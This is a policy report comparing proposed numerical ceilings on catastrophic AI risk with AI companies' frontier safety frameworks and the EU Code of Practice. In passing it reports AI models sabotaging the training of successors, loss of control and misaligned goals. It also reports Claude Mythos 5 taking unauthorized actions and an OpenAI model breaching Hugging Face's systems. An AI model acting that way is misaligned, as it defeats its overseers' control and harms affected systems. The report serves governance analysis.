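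Extending these limits to human extinction, which they weren't designed for, gives a rough comparison. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people, 8 million times as many as the 1,000-death accident. If the permitted frequency fell in proportion, the British limit for extinction would be a 1 in 80 billion chance per year.

### How scope changes the number

The US used to limit the risk from each of three rocket-launch hazards to 30 in a million. Replacing those limits with a single limit of 100 in a million on the combined risk hardly changed the total permitted risk, but it gave companies more flexibility. A launch with a risk of 80 in a million from debris and 5 in a million from each of the other two hazards would fail the old rule and pass the new one.

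How strict a risk limit is also depends on the area it covers. In 1983 the US nuclear regulator planned to average the cancer risk over everyone within 50 miles of a plant, but its 1986 goals used 10 miles. The larger circle has 25 times the area, so if people live evenly across it and all the harm falls within 10 miles, averaging over 50 miles makes the same plant look 25 times safer. An AI model can cause harm anywhere, so Koessler and colleagues suggest that its limit may need to cover the whole world.

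A regulator also has to decide which harms count. A limit might cover attacks by malicious users but leave out indirect effects, such as hardship among workers who lose their jobs to AI. For dangers that existed before AI, Koessler and colleagues would usually limit only the marginal risk, the increase that AI causes over some baseline. But Ziosi and colleagues found that developers use inconsistent baselines.

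### What limits have people proposed for AI?

The strictest figure for acceptable risk comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook. He testified in December 2025, before the trial between Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. According to PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, Russell thought humanity would accept an extinction risk of about 1 in 100 million per year, comparable to the background risk from asteroids. The New World reports that he wants developers to show before deployment that the risk of losing control is below a defined limit.

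Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) proposed limits stated in words in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*. A model crosses their limit for weapons of mass destruction if it is substantially more useful to an attacker than existing sources such as scientific papers. The difference must be more than merely detectable to count as substantial. They chose conservative limits because reliable probabilities are not available. For models whose weights anyone can download, they suggest a limit about halfway to human expert ability.

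They also warn against using existing models as the baseline. If each new model were allowed to be 10 percent riskier than the last, the risk after ten releases would be 2.6 times as high, even if every model complied.

An expert meeting at Oxford discussed risk tiers, which are bands of risk with a planned response for each. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a 1 percent chance of serious harm might be acceptable but a 5 percent chance might not. These figures are examples, not recommendations, but 1 percent would be extremely lenient by nuclear standards if "serious" meant thousands of deaths.

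The table sets these beside two proposals from the first section.

| Source | Harm | Limit | Period | Scope | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell | Human extinction | 1 in 100 million | Year | Advanced AI that could escape control | Similar to natural risks such as asteroids |
| AI Futures Project | Existential catastrophe | 1%, as an example | Month | Each frontier company | Caps the risk a company may take, as judged by outsiders |
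| Campos and colleagues | Damage to critical infrastructure | 10% | Year | Attacks that a language model enables | Example of a numerical limit on a harm described in words |
| Caputo and colleagues | "Serious" harm | 1% acceptable, 5% not | Not stated | One AI system | Illustration of how tiers work |
| Raman and colleagues | Attacks with weapons of mass destruction | Substantially more help than existing sources | Not stated | One model | Caution where probabilities are unreliable |

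### How do these limits compare with stated risks?

Several prominent researchers think the danger is far above Russell's limit. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent. Franzen reports this estimate in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026) but does not share the worry. In October Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, put the ten-year risk at one in three, according to *Alex Turner Puts AI’s 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity at One in Three* (EconoTimes, 2026). In *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, Gardels quotes Russell as saying that company heads give odds of 10 to 50 percent if they succeed in building AI with general human-level ability.

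Others describe the risk without giving a number. According to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026), Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that September, wrote of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

A broader survey of AI researchers in 2023 produced lower figures. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 respondents to that survey gave a median probability of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent for extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, with no time limit. The audience at the public event, a self-selected group at Harvard, averaged about 50 percent.

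Individual estimates of the existential risk from AI range from about zero, by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99 percent, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey, found that the experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least worried. Ignorance may make people complacent, but people who are already worried may also read more about safety.

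A 10 percent risk over ten years is about 1 percent per year, a million times Russell's limit. Even someone who gave Hubinger's estimate only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, and otherwise saw no danger, would put the risk at 1 in 100,000 per year, which is still 1,000 times the limit. In practice, Russell's limit would forbid the most advanced systems until developers had far stronger evidence of safety than anyone has now. A cap of 1 percent per month, by contrast, would let a single company run a risk of about 11 percent per year, roughly 11 times Hubinger's estimate.

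### Can benefits justify a higher limit?

Koessler and colleagues would let regulators set a more lenient limit for a more beneficial technology. Caputo and colleagues also want benefits considered, though they think nobody can yet measure them well enough to compare them properly with the risks. Raman and colleagues hold that no benefit could justify an intolerable risk, but they accept trade-offs at lower levels of risk, which leaves open where the intolerable level begins.

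Suppose an AI system would save a million lives a year through better medicine, and that we count only people alive today. The expected deaths would equal the lives saved if the extinction risk were 1 in 8,000 per year (1 million ÷ 8 billion). That is 12,500 times Russell's limit, so someone who puts enough weight on the benefits could accept a much higher risk than he does.

However, this comparison assumes that the alternative is never building the system, when it may be building it later. Suppose that building the system now carries a one-time extinction risk of 1 in 1,000, and that five more years of safety work would cut this to 1 in 10,000. During the wait, 5 million people would die whom the medicine would have saved, but the lower extinction risk would save 7.2 million lives in expectation. The mathematician Gowers (2026) notes in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from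 AI?* that reducing the risk by even 0.1 percentage points would save over eight million lives in expectation.

### Do future people count?

Extinction would also prevent future generations from being born. Benthall's *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)* (2026) observes that the loss could include all human life until the sun burns out. If the future holds just 1,000 people for each person alive today, and their lives count equally, the break-even risk in the medical example falls from 1 in 8,000 to about 1 in 8 million per year.

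Future people could benefit from AI medicine too, but a short delay would make little difference to most of them. Someone born in 2300 would hardly be affected by whether a cure arrived in 2030 or 2035. But some philosophers hold that never being born harms nobody, so extinction would mainly be bad for the people it killed. A regulator might also discount future lives, as governments often discount future money. At 3 percent a year, a life lost 200 years from now would count for about 1/370 of a life lost today.

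Russell's comparison with asteroids partly avoids this dispute, because an asteroid that wiped out humanity would destroy the same future. But people did not choose the risk from asteroids, and governments pay astronomers to look for dangerous ones. People who live with a natural risk would not necessarily agree to a second risk of the same size.

### Does a probability of extinction mean anything?

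Russell doubts the published estimates. In his testimony he mentioned a 25 percent figure from the economist Daron Acemoglu and said he didn't know where it came from, except that it was Acemoglu's best guess. He said it is very difficult to put a reliable percentage on the risk, partly because nobody understands how the systems work. In Handelsblatt's *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* (2026), he added that "safe" is hard to define for AI, though fairly easy to define for an airplane.

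Benthall objects that "AI" is too vague to name a hazard and asks what outcome could be "similarly bad" to extinction. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), people inside an AI company may use a 10 percent estimate as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, but almost nobody would accept such odds from a plane, a drug or a reactor.

These objections are stronger against the estimates than against having a limit. A limit of 1 in 100 million sets how convincing the evidence of safety must be, and a developer who can't produce a credible estimate has not met it. But perhaps nobody can meet it, however safe the system is. Where numbers are too uncertain, Caputo and colleagues suggest tiers based on scenarios. The top tier would be a full disaster of a given kind, and partial signs of it would put a system in a lower tier. This avoids a false appearance of precision,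 but someone still has to decide which signs are bad enough to stop a release.

### Who may set the limit?

Caputo and colleagues describe how much AI risk to accept as an important political question that governments have so far left to AI companies. Experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues strongly opposed letting companies decide alone (−1.43) and mildly opposed leaving the decision to governments alone (−0.42). They preferred panels that include governments, companies, academics, civil society and the people affected (1.08).

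The main objection to letting companies decide is their conflict of interest, since other people would bear most of the harm. Competition adds to the problem. According to Fortune (2026), Russell believes that the heads of the main AI companies would like to stop racing, but that investors would remove any who stopped alone. NDTV reports that he has asked governments to set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence. Koessler and colleagues also consider regulators the most legitimate decision-makers.

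Companies know more about their own models than a regulator does, but the regulator could use that knowledge without letting them choose the limit. A national regulator, however, answers only to its own citizens, while a model can harm people anywhere. Raman and colleagues point out that infrastructure damage that a rich country could afford to repair might be catastrophic in a poorer one.

Public opinion gives only rough guidance. In a 2025 survey of 2,000 American adults, a majority opposed developing human-level AI until someone proves it safe and controllable, according to *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such restrictions. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27 percent of 3,008 registered voters polled thought AI would probably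 cause human extinction, but only 6 percent ranked AI among their top two issues. The low ranking doesn't show that voters accept the risk, because they may think voting can't change it or may worry more about immediate needs such as rent.

Koessler and colleagues argue that companies already choose how much risk to accept, if only implicitly, whenever they develop or release a model, even though some people may think the choice too hard or too political to make. A company that releases a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe has accepted that risk for everyone, even if it never estimated the figure. Stating a limit would not make the choice correct, but it would let outsiders see it and object before the release. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* urges companies to state their limits, ideally as a probability and a severity for each kind of harm.

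## Have AI companies committed to ceilings or to safeguards?

In May 2024, sixteen AI companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul hosted by the British and South Korean governments. Each agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks from a model, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". Each also agreed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep risks below those thresholds.

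The Seoul commitments did not require a risk ceiling, because a footnote let companies define their thresholds by a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model. One company could therefore cap the yearly chance of an attack that kills thousands at 1 in 100,000, while another could promise to install filters once its model was able to help a novice make a pathogen. Both would have kept the commitments, though only the first would have set a risk ceiling. Almost every company that later published a framework took the second approach.

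### What Anthropic first promised

Anthropic had published the first policy of this kind in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit. Its Responsible Scaling Policy matched groups of safeguards, called AI Safety Levels, to levels of capability. Anthropic described levels 2 and 3 in detail and left level 4 and above largely undefined. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a version from May of that year, still called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without measures that "will keep risks below acceptable levels".

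That promise combined a ceiling with a list of safeguards. Anthropic set the ceiling at "acceptable levels" without giving a figure. In practice, employees could check only whether the listed safeguards were in place.

The first policy did include one numerical safety margin. Anthropic's tests were supposed to leave a sixfold buffer, so that a model that passed could be scaled up about six times before reaching a dangerous threshold. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the buffer with a general requirement to estimate how further scaling would affect a model, explaining that the science of testing was too immature to predict how large the buffer should be. Anthropic (2026) also acknowledges, on its page of policy updates, that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the buffer.

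The promise to pause also had an exception, whose history Williams and Freund trace in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the AI governance institute GovAI. In 2023, Anthropic could loosen its own rules only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless and clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. From 2024, it could do so if any competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

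### The 2026 rewrite

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0. The old policy had committed it to "reduce our models' absolute risk levels to acceptable levels", whatever other developers did. Anthropic explains the change in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which reached version 3.4 in July. The company now holds that "what matters is the risk to the ecosystem as a whole", and that a careful developer who paused alone might only let careless ones take the lead.

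The new policy has one column for what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors, and another for what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations "unilaterally".

The columns differ, for example, on biological weapons. Once a model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make such weapons, Anthropic plans to keep its filters, access controls, jailbreak testing and security at least as strong as they are now. The industry column's standard is instead a strong argument that individuals and small teams "will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm", which sets a ceiling on added risk in words. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but does not guarantee that it will.

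The gap is wider for models that could sabotage important work, for example by tampering with the training of their successors. In the industry column, Anthropic asks developers for a strong argument that such sabotage by their models will not substantially raise the odds of a global catastrophe. Anthropic itself promises to publish what its models can do, how it monitors them and how large it thinks the risk is. In the rewrite, Anthropic thus put most of the ceilings in the industry column and most of the safeguards in the column of its own commitments.

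Anthropic also changed a threshold that it was close to reaching. Under the old policy, if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, Anthropic had to explain how it had reduced the resulting risks to acceptable levels. On February 10, Anthropic reported that its latest model had not crossed this threshold but that ruling it out was becoming increasingly difficult. Two weeks later, Anthropic dropped the threshold in version 3.0 of the policy and kept only a higher one, for a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. It did not avoid the analysis, because it had already volunteered to write reports on the risk of sabotage from its new models, but it no longer had to show that the risk was acceptable.

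The remaining threshold includes a number, but it measures the pace of AI progress rather than risk. Anthropic considers the threshold crossed if AI research by AI seems to have doubled that pace, so that one year brings as much progress as two used to. If a normal year multiplied effective scale by 9, a year at the threshold would multiply it by about 81. In July 2026 Anthropic added that the overall pace must double. The threshold would not be met if AI tools doubled researchers' contribution but other sources of progress shrank enough to keep the overall pace level.

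On November 10, Anthropic announced in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company as basing this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, Anthropic had judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 alone did not meet the threshold. The company plans to respond with a list of safeguards, including research on stronger security, central logs of all critical AI development, tests of its models' behavior and outside review of its risk assessments. The list does not include a level of risk at which Anthropic would stop.

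### Was dropping the promise a mistake?

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, has defended it at length. According to Williams and Freund, he says the biggest change in the new policy is the move away from an implied promise to pause. Besides the problem of pausing alone, Anthropic argues that the old rules discouraged it from declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold, because doing so would have triggered very expensive safeguards or a pause.

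The thresholds were also harder to apply than Anthropic had expected. Anthropic (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology, where its models pass most of the quick tests. The company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the test results don't show that it is high. Laboratory trials take so long that more powerful models are available before the results come in. Some of the safeguards at the higher levels may also be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cites a report by the research organization RAND, which found that security good enough to stop the most capable states' top-priority operations is "currently not possible".

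Williams and Freund first reacted negatively to the change and then warmed to it. They reason that Anthropic might have fallen behind if it had honored the promise, and that if it had used the exception instead, it would have been tempted to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They think it was better to drop the promise openly than to keep one that Anthropic would not follow.

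Williams and Freund still see a drawback to the rewrite. A company that has promised to pause but releases a dangerous model anyway faces scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators. If it has only promised to publish its assessment, it can call the risk unacceptable and release the model without breaking its promise. Before the rewrite, Anthropic started from strong future safeguards and could weaken them if competitors did not keep up. It now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. Williams and Freund would have liked more promises that cost little and don't depend on anyone else, such as minimum staffing for safety goals.

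How much the public lost depends on whether Anthropic would ever have paused under the old policy. Williams and Freund already thought a pause was unlikely, and they add that the exception had always made the promise conditional. But they note that many people understood the promise as binding and that Anthropic did not correct them.

Other critics are harsher. On November 18, 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the statement's organizers cited the dropped promise. The statement also accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The signers include safety researchers and people who want AI development to speed up, so they don't all want the same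 remedy.

Twelve days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that Anthropic had decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security". No incident prompted the delay. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news. Stuart Russell's view that investors would remove any company head who stopped alone may therefore not apply to short delays.

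Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the right choices can make the risks of AI "very small". The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz responds in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, apart from economic and social effects. But he considers even Anthropic's standard "still woefully inadequate" for superintelligence, and thinks Anthropic pushes others to race by racing to the front itself.

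The delay held back a more dangerous model until its protections improved, as a ceiling is meant to do. But Anthropic chose the standard and the date, and outsiders have no stated level of risk to check either against.

### Do Anthropic's Risk Reports give a probability?

Under the new policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. For each threat, it must assess the risk that remains after safeguards, in absolute terms and not only in comparison with competitors. It must then give an overall assessment and explain whether the benefits justify the risk. The chief executive and the official in charge of the policy decide whether the assessment is adequate. If a comparison with other companies' models plays a major part in their decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees Anthropic's mission, must also approve the decision.

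When Anthropic introduced its risk reports, it wrote that they "quantify risk across all our deployed models". But its August 2026 *Risk Report* (2026) states its main conclusions about misaligned models in words, through eight claims that give no numerical probabilities. (A misaligned model is one that pursues goals its developers did not intend.) The claims include that hidden, severe misalignment running through all of a model's behavior is "very unlikely", and that safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment did exist.

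Readers can take these words very differently. One reader might take "very unlikely" to mean 1 percent and "somewhat likely" to mean 70 percent, which leaves a 30 percent chance that the safeguards fail. If such a model would cause a catastrophe whenever they failed, the risk would be 0.01 × 0.3, or 0.3 percent. Another reader might take the same words to mean 5 percent and 55 percent, which would make the risk 0.05 × 0.45, or about 2.3 percent. The first risk is below a 1 percent ceiling and the second is above it, so someone enforcing that ceiling would need to know which Anthropic meant.

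The reports are still useful. They cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally, and Williams and Freund found that no other frontier developer gave such a structured explanation of its decisions to proceed. But Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress. It must seek outside review only if a report covers a model over the threshold for automated research and leaves out important information, or if the Trust asks for a review.

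The August report also shows how a company can reach a decision without a limit. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said its most capable models would not require a pause if the safeguards in the 186-page report were followed. About two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, after two incidents reported in July. In one, Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026).

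### How OpenAI handled its first "Critical" model

OpenAI began with something closer to a ceiling, a limit on residual risk stated in words rather than numbers. Under its first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, it rated the risk from each model as low, medium, high or critical, both before and after safeguards. It would release a model only if the rating after safeguards was medium or lower, and would keep developing one only if that rating was high or lower.

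In April 2025 OpenAI replaced the four ratings with two capability thresholds, High and Critical. Under its revised *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not release a model with a High capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. For a Critical capability, it must do the same during development, even if it has no plans to release the model. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or serious injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it sets no numerical limit on the probability of such harm. A group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, with oversight from a board committee.

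*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* describes the revised structure as more sensible but concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI does not say how confident it must be that its safeguards work.

OpenAI first used the Critical threshold in August 2026, when it found early signs that a model called Astra might have reached it for hacking. Another unreleased OpenAI model had meanwhile breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI tightened security around its research and paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

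On September 1, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was Critical. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Two days later, OpenAI released it broadly as GPT-6 Astra, with what its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly stronger protections against harmful hacking.

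The release is consistent with the framework, because a "Critical" rating determines which safeguards a model needs, not whether it can be released. The 2023 rules would have required OpenAI to rate the remaining risk as medium or lower before release. That might not have changed the outcome, because OpenAI would have done the rating itself. But OpenAI would have had to state publicly that the most dangerous hacking model it had built now posed at most a medium risk, and outsiders could have disputed that.

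### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind also uses capability thresholds, which it calls Critical Capability Levels. When a model reaches one, the company tightens security and prepares a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model is safe enough for its intended use. An internal governance body decides whether the argument is good enough.

Meta's February 2025 framework started from particular disasters, such as the spread of an engineered pathogen. If a model gave significant help toward one of them, Meta would rate its risk as high and not release it until safeguards had reduced the risk to moderate. If a model would "uniquely enable" one, Meta would rate its risk as critical and stop development until it found a way to reduce the risk.

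xAI published numerical limits in August 2025. Besides its limit of 1 in 20 restricted questions, it set a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a test of whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. Both are limits on a measurement. Suppose one xAI model answers 4 percent of the restricted questions, and its successor also answers 4 percent but gives attackers ten times as much help with each answer. Both models pass, though the second is about ten times as dangerous. A model that lied in 49 percent of the MASK tests would pass too.

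| Company and date of framework | Trigger | What the company must then do | Numerical limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Capability or use, such as real help with biological weapons | Keep listed safeguards in place and report on the risk | None on risk |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | High or Critical capability | "Sufficiently minimize" the risk before release, and during development if Critical | None on likelihood |
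| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Critical Capability Level | Tighten security and approve a safety case before release | None on risk |
| Meta, February 2025 | Significant or unique help toward a listed disaster | Bring the risk down to "moderate", or stop development | None on risk |
| xAI, August 2025 | Scores on selected tests | Add safeguards until the scores meet the cut-offs | Under 1 in 20 restricted questions answered; under 1 in 2 dishonest on MASK |

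Several companies leave room to relax these rules if a competitor is less careful. OpenAI may "adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without similar protections, according to the news report *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025). In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

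A year before Anthropic, Google DeepMind took a similar position. In its February 2025 framework, it presented its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others did the same. Meta's critical level also depended on other companies, because it covered only models that would "uniquely" make a disaster possible. If a competitor's model already did so, Meta's model might fall below the critical level without any change to the model itself.

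### How independent reviewers grade the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the December 2025 assessment, is the most detailed comparison. It scored the published frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria cover identifying risks, analyzing them, reducing them and governing the whole process. The frameworks scored between 8 and 35 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 percent.

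Almost none of the twelve companies had stated a numerical risk tolerance or a level of capability at which it would pause development. The low scores are partly due to the criteria, which the reviewers took from industries where numerical limits are common. A company that relies on capability thresholds therefore loses points even if it applies them strictly. The reviewers also graded documents, and a company may behave better or worse than its framework suggests. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both held back training although no number in their published rules required it.

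The Future of Life Institute has a panel of outside experts grade companies on their conduct as well as their documents. In its December 2025 index, no company scored above a D for its plans to prevent a catastrophe from superhuman AI. The institute campaigns for strict limits on such systems, but the other review, which used different methods, also found the companies weakest on the largest risks.

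### Which commitments amount to ceilings?

Of these five companies, Meta comes closest to committing to a ceiling. It limits the risk that remains after safeguards and commits to withholding a model that exceeds the limit. OpenAI's promise to "sufficiently minimize" risk takes the same form, but its limit is even vaguer. Google DeepMind's limit depends on what its own reviewers accept in a safety case. These are at best ceilings stated in words, and each is interpreted by the company that wants to release the model.

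Anthropic has kept a ceiling for two situations, both involving models above its threshold for automated research. If it has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic will match their overall level of protection or delay until it can.

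Neither situation is likely to arise often. Amodei himself writes that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*), so Anthropic will seldom have clear evidence of a long lead. A single careless competitor would also release it from the second commitment.

A company can also rewrite its own ceiling. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, each approved by its board. OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting its framework because its models were approaching or reaching the framework's critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

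## What do the EU code and US laws require?

A company cannot rewrite a law the way it can rewrite a risk ceiling it set for itself. The European Union, California and New York have all passed laws on frontier AI, but none of these laws sets a maximum probability of catastrophe. Each requires companies to write down their own thresholds and gives a public authority some power to enforce those thresholds.

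The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", its term for the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses this risk. The companies must test their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure, but the Act sets no maximum level of risk.

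The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, describes one way to meet these duties. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies may choose another. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the rules on acceptable risk. Meta, whose own framework came closest to a ceiling, refused to sign and argued that the code went further than the Act.

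### How a company decides that a risk is acceptable

Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the official English text. Before releasing a model, a company that signed the chapter must:

1. identify the systemic risks from the model
2. analyze each one and estimate its probability and severity
3. compare the results with criteria that it has already written down, leaving a safety margin
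4. go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable, and otherwise add protections and start again

Companies must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. They must also look for other risks, such as threats to infrastructure or democratic processes.

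Under Measure 3.4, a company may express its estimates in numbers or in words, so it can comply without giving any probabilities. The chapter's examples include a score such as "moderate", a pair of ratings such as "unlikely" and "high", and a range of percentages paired with a range of damage in euros.

Measure 4.1 requires the company to define measurable tiers for each of the four mandatory risks, based on what a model can do. The company may add estimates of risk to these definitions, so the code makes capability thresholds compulsory and risk thresholds optional. At least one tier must lie beyond the current model's abilities. The company must also describe the safeguards that each tier would require, and forecast when its models will pass the highest tier they have reached so far.

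The company must then justify how these tiers ensure that both the individual risks and the overall risk are acceptable, since several small risks can add up. If a model had a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of causing a catastrophe through each of the four risks that companies must assess, its overall risk would be about 4 in 10,000. A company that accepts at most 2 in 10,000 overall could not release that model, even if it would have accepted each risk separately.

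The safety margin has to allow for the possibility that the model may improve after the assessment, that the testers may have failed to bring out its full ability, and that attackers may get around the safeguards. Suppose a company decides that a model needs stronger protections once it can complete 60 percent of a set of laboratory-planning tasks. If better prompting usually adds 10 points to such scores and later upgrades add 5, the company should strengthen its protections at 45 percent. The code requires the margin to be "appropriate" but doesn't specify its size, which leaves companies with the problem that led Anthropic to drop its sixfold buffer.

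Under Measure 4.2, the company may develop, release or use the model only if it has found the risks acceptable. If they are not acceptable, or soon won't be, it must take steps such as restricting or recalling the model and adding safeguards, and then repeat the assessment. A developer under a risk ceiling would follow the same process.

### The company sets the level

The code works like a risk ceiling, but each company sets its own limit. One company could accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe and another only 1 in a million, and both could comply if they justified their choices.

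CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, still sees an advantage in making companies define their criteria in advance, because they then can't loosen them when they want to release a particular model. The code does let a company update its framework, so it can still loosen a limit between models. But it must record what it changed and why, and give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, access to the new version within five business days.

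The company must also justify its decision in a Model Report to the AI Office, explaining in detail why the risks are acceptable, how large the safety margins are and what would make the justification fail. The report is due by the day of release, though in some cases the company may send a shorter version first and the rest up to 15 business days later. The AI Office can object afterwards, but the company doesn't need its approval to release the model.

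Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, objects that the office is enforcing definitions it has little power over. Companies decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, and nobody requires them to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them.

The same freedom makes companies hard to compare. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that companies use different methods, baselines and reporting formats for biological risk, and that they pay less consistent attention to programs that give trusted users special access. This matters for a model such as Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic offers only to authorized organizations.

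The code limits this discretion in one respect: companies must test models and estimate risk with methods that are at least "state of the art". If one company developed a reliable way to quantify biological risk, the AI Office could argue, without any change to the code, that the others had to match it.

### Models that are "similarly safe or safer"

The code also contains a relative test, which lets a company skip some of the work if a new model is no more dangerous than an older "safe reference model". The new model must not create any materially different route to disaster, and it must score no higher than the reference model on tests of general and dangerous abilities, apart from negligible or harmless differences. The company must also have no other reason to think the risk has materially increased. If the model passes for a given risk, the company need not hire outside evaluators for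 that risk, and if it passes for every risk, the company also need not update the Model Report every six months.

A model can serve as the reference model, or standard of safety, if it went through the full assessment and the company found its risks acceptable. A model that was already on the market before July 2025 can also serve, even if nobody ever compared it with a limit, provided there are no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

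To prevent the gradual rise in risk that Raman and colleagues warned of, the drafters required newer reference models to pass the full assessment and companies to leave a wide safety margin in the comparison. They also limited reference models to those a company has inside knowledge of. This rules out most competitors' models, so a company can't call its model safe just because a rival has released an equally dangerous one.

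The EU code exempts a model from its rules against theft if the model is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. A thief would gain little from stealing the weaker model beyond what is already freely available. But when one company publishes the weights of a powerful model, other companies no longer have to follow those rules for their less capable models.

### From "intolerable" to "acceptable"

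The drafters never proposed a numerical limit. Their first draft, of November 2024, followed the Seoul commitments and asked companies to define tiers of severity, including one at which the risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in March 2025, asked companies to compare each model's risks with acceptance criteria set beforehand and to let the comparison inform their decision. The final text makes that decision depend on the comparison.

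The change of wording matters when the evidence is unclear. Suppose a company estimates the chance of a catastrophe at between 1 in a million and 1 in 100. If it only had to stop when a risk was intolerable, it could argue that nobody had shown this risk to be intolerable. Under the final text, it has to show that the risk is acceptable, which is hard with such a wide range.

### What the AI Office has done

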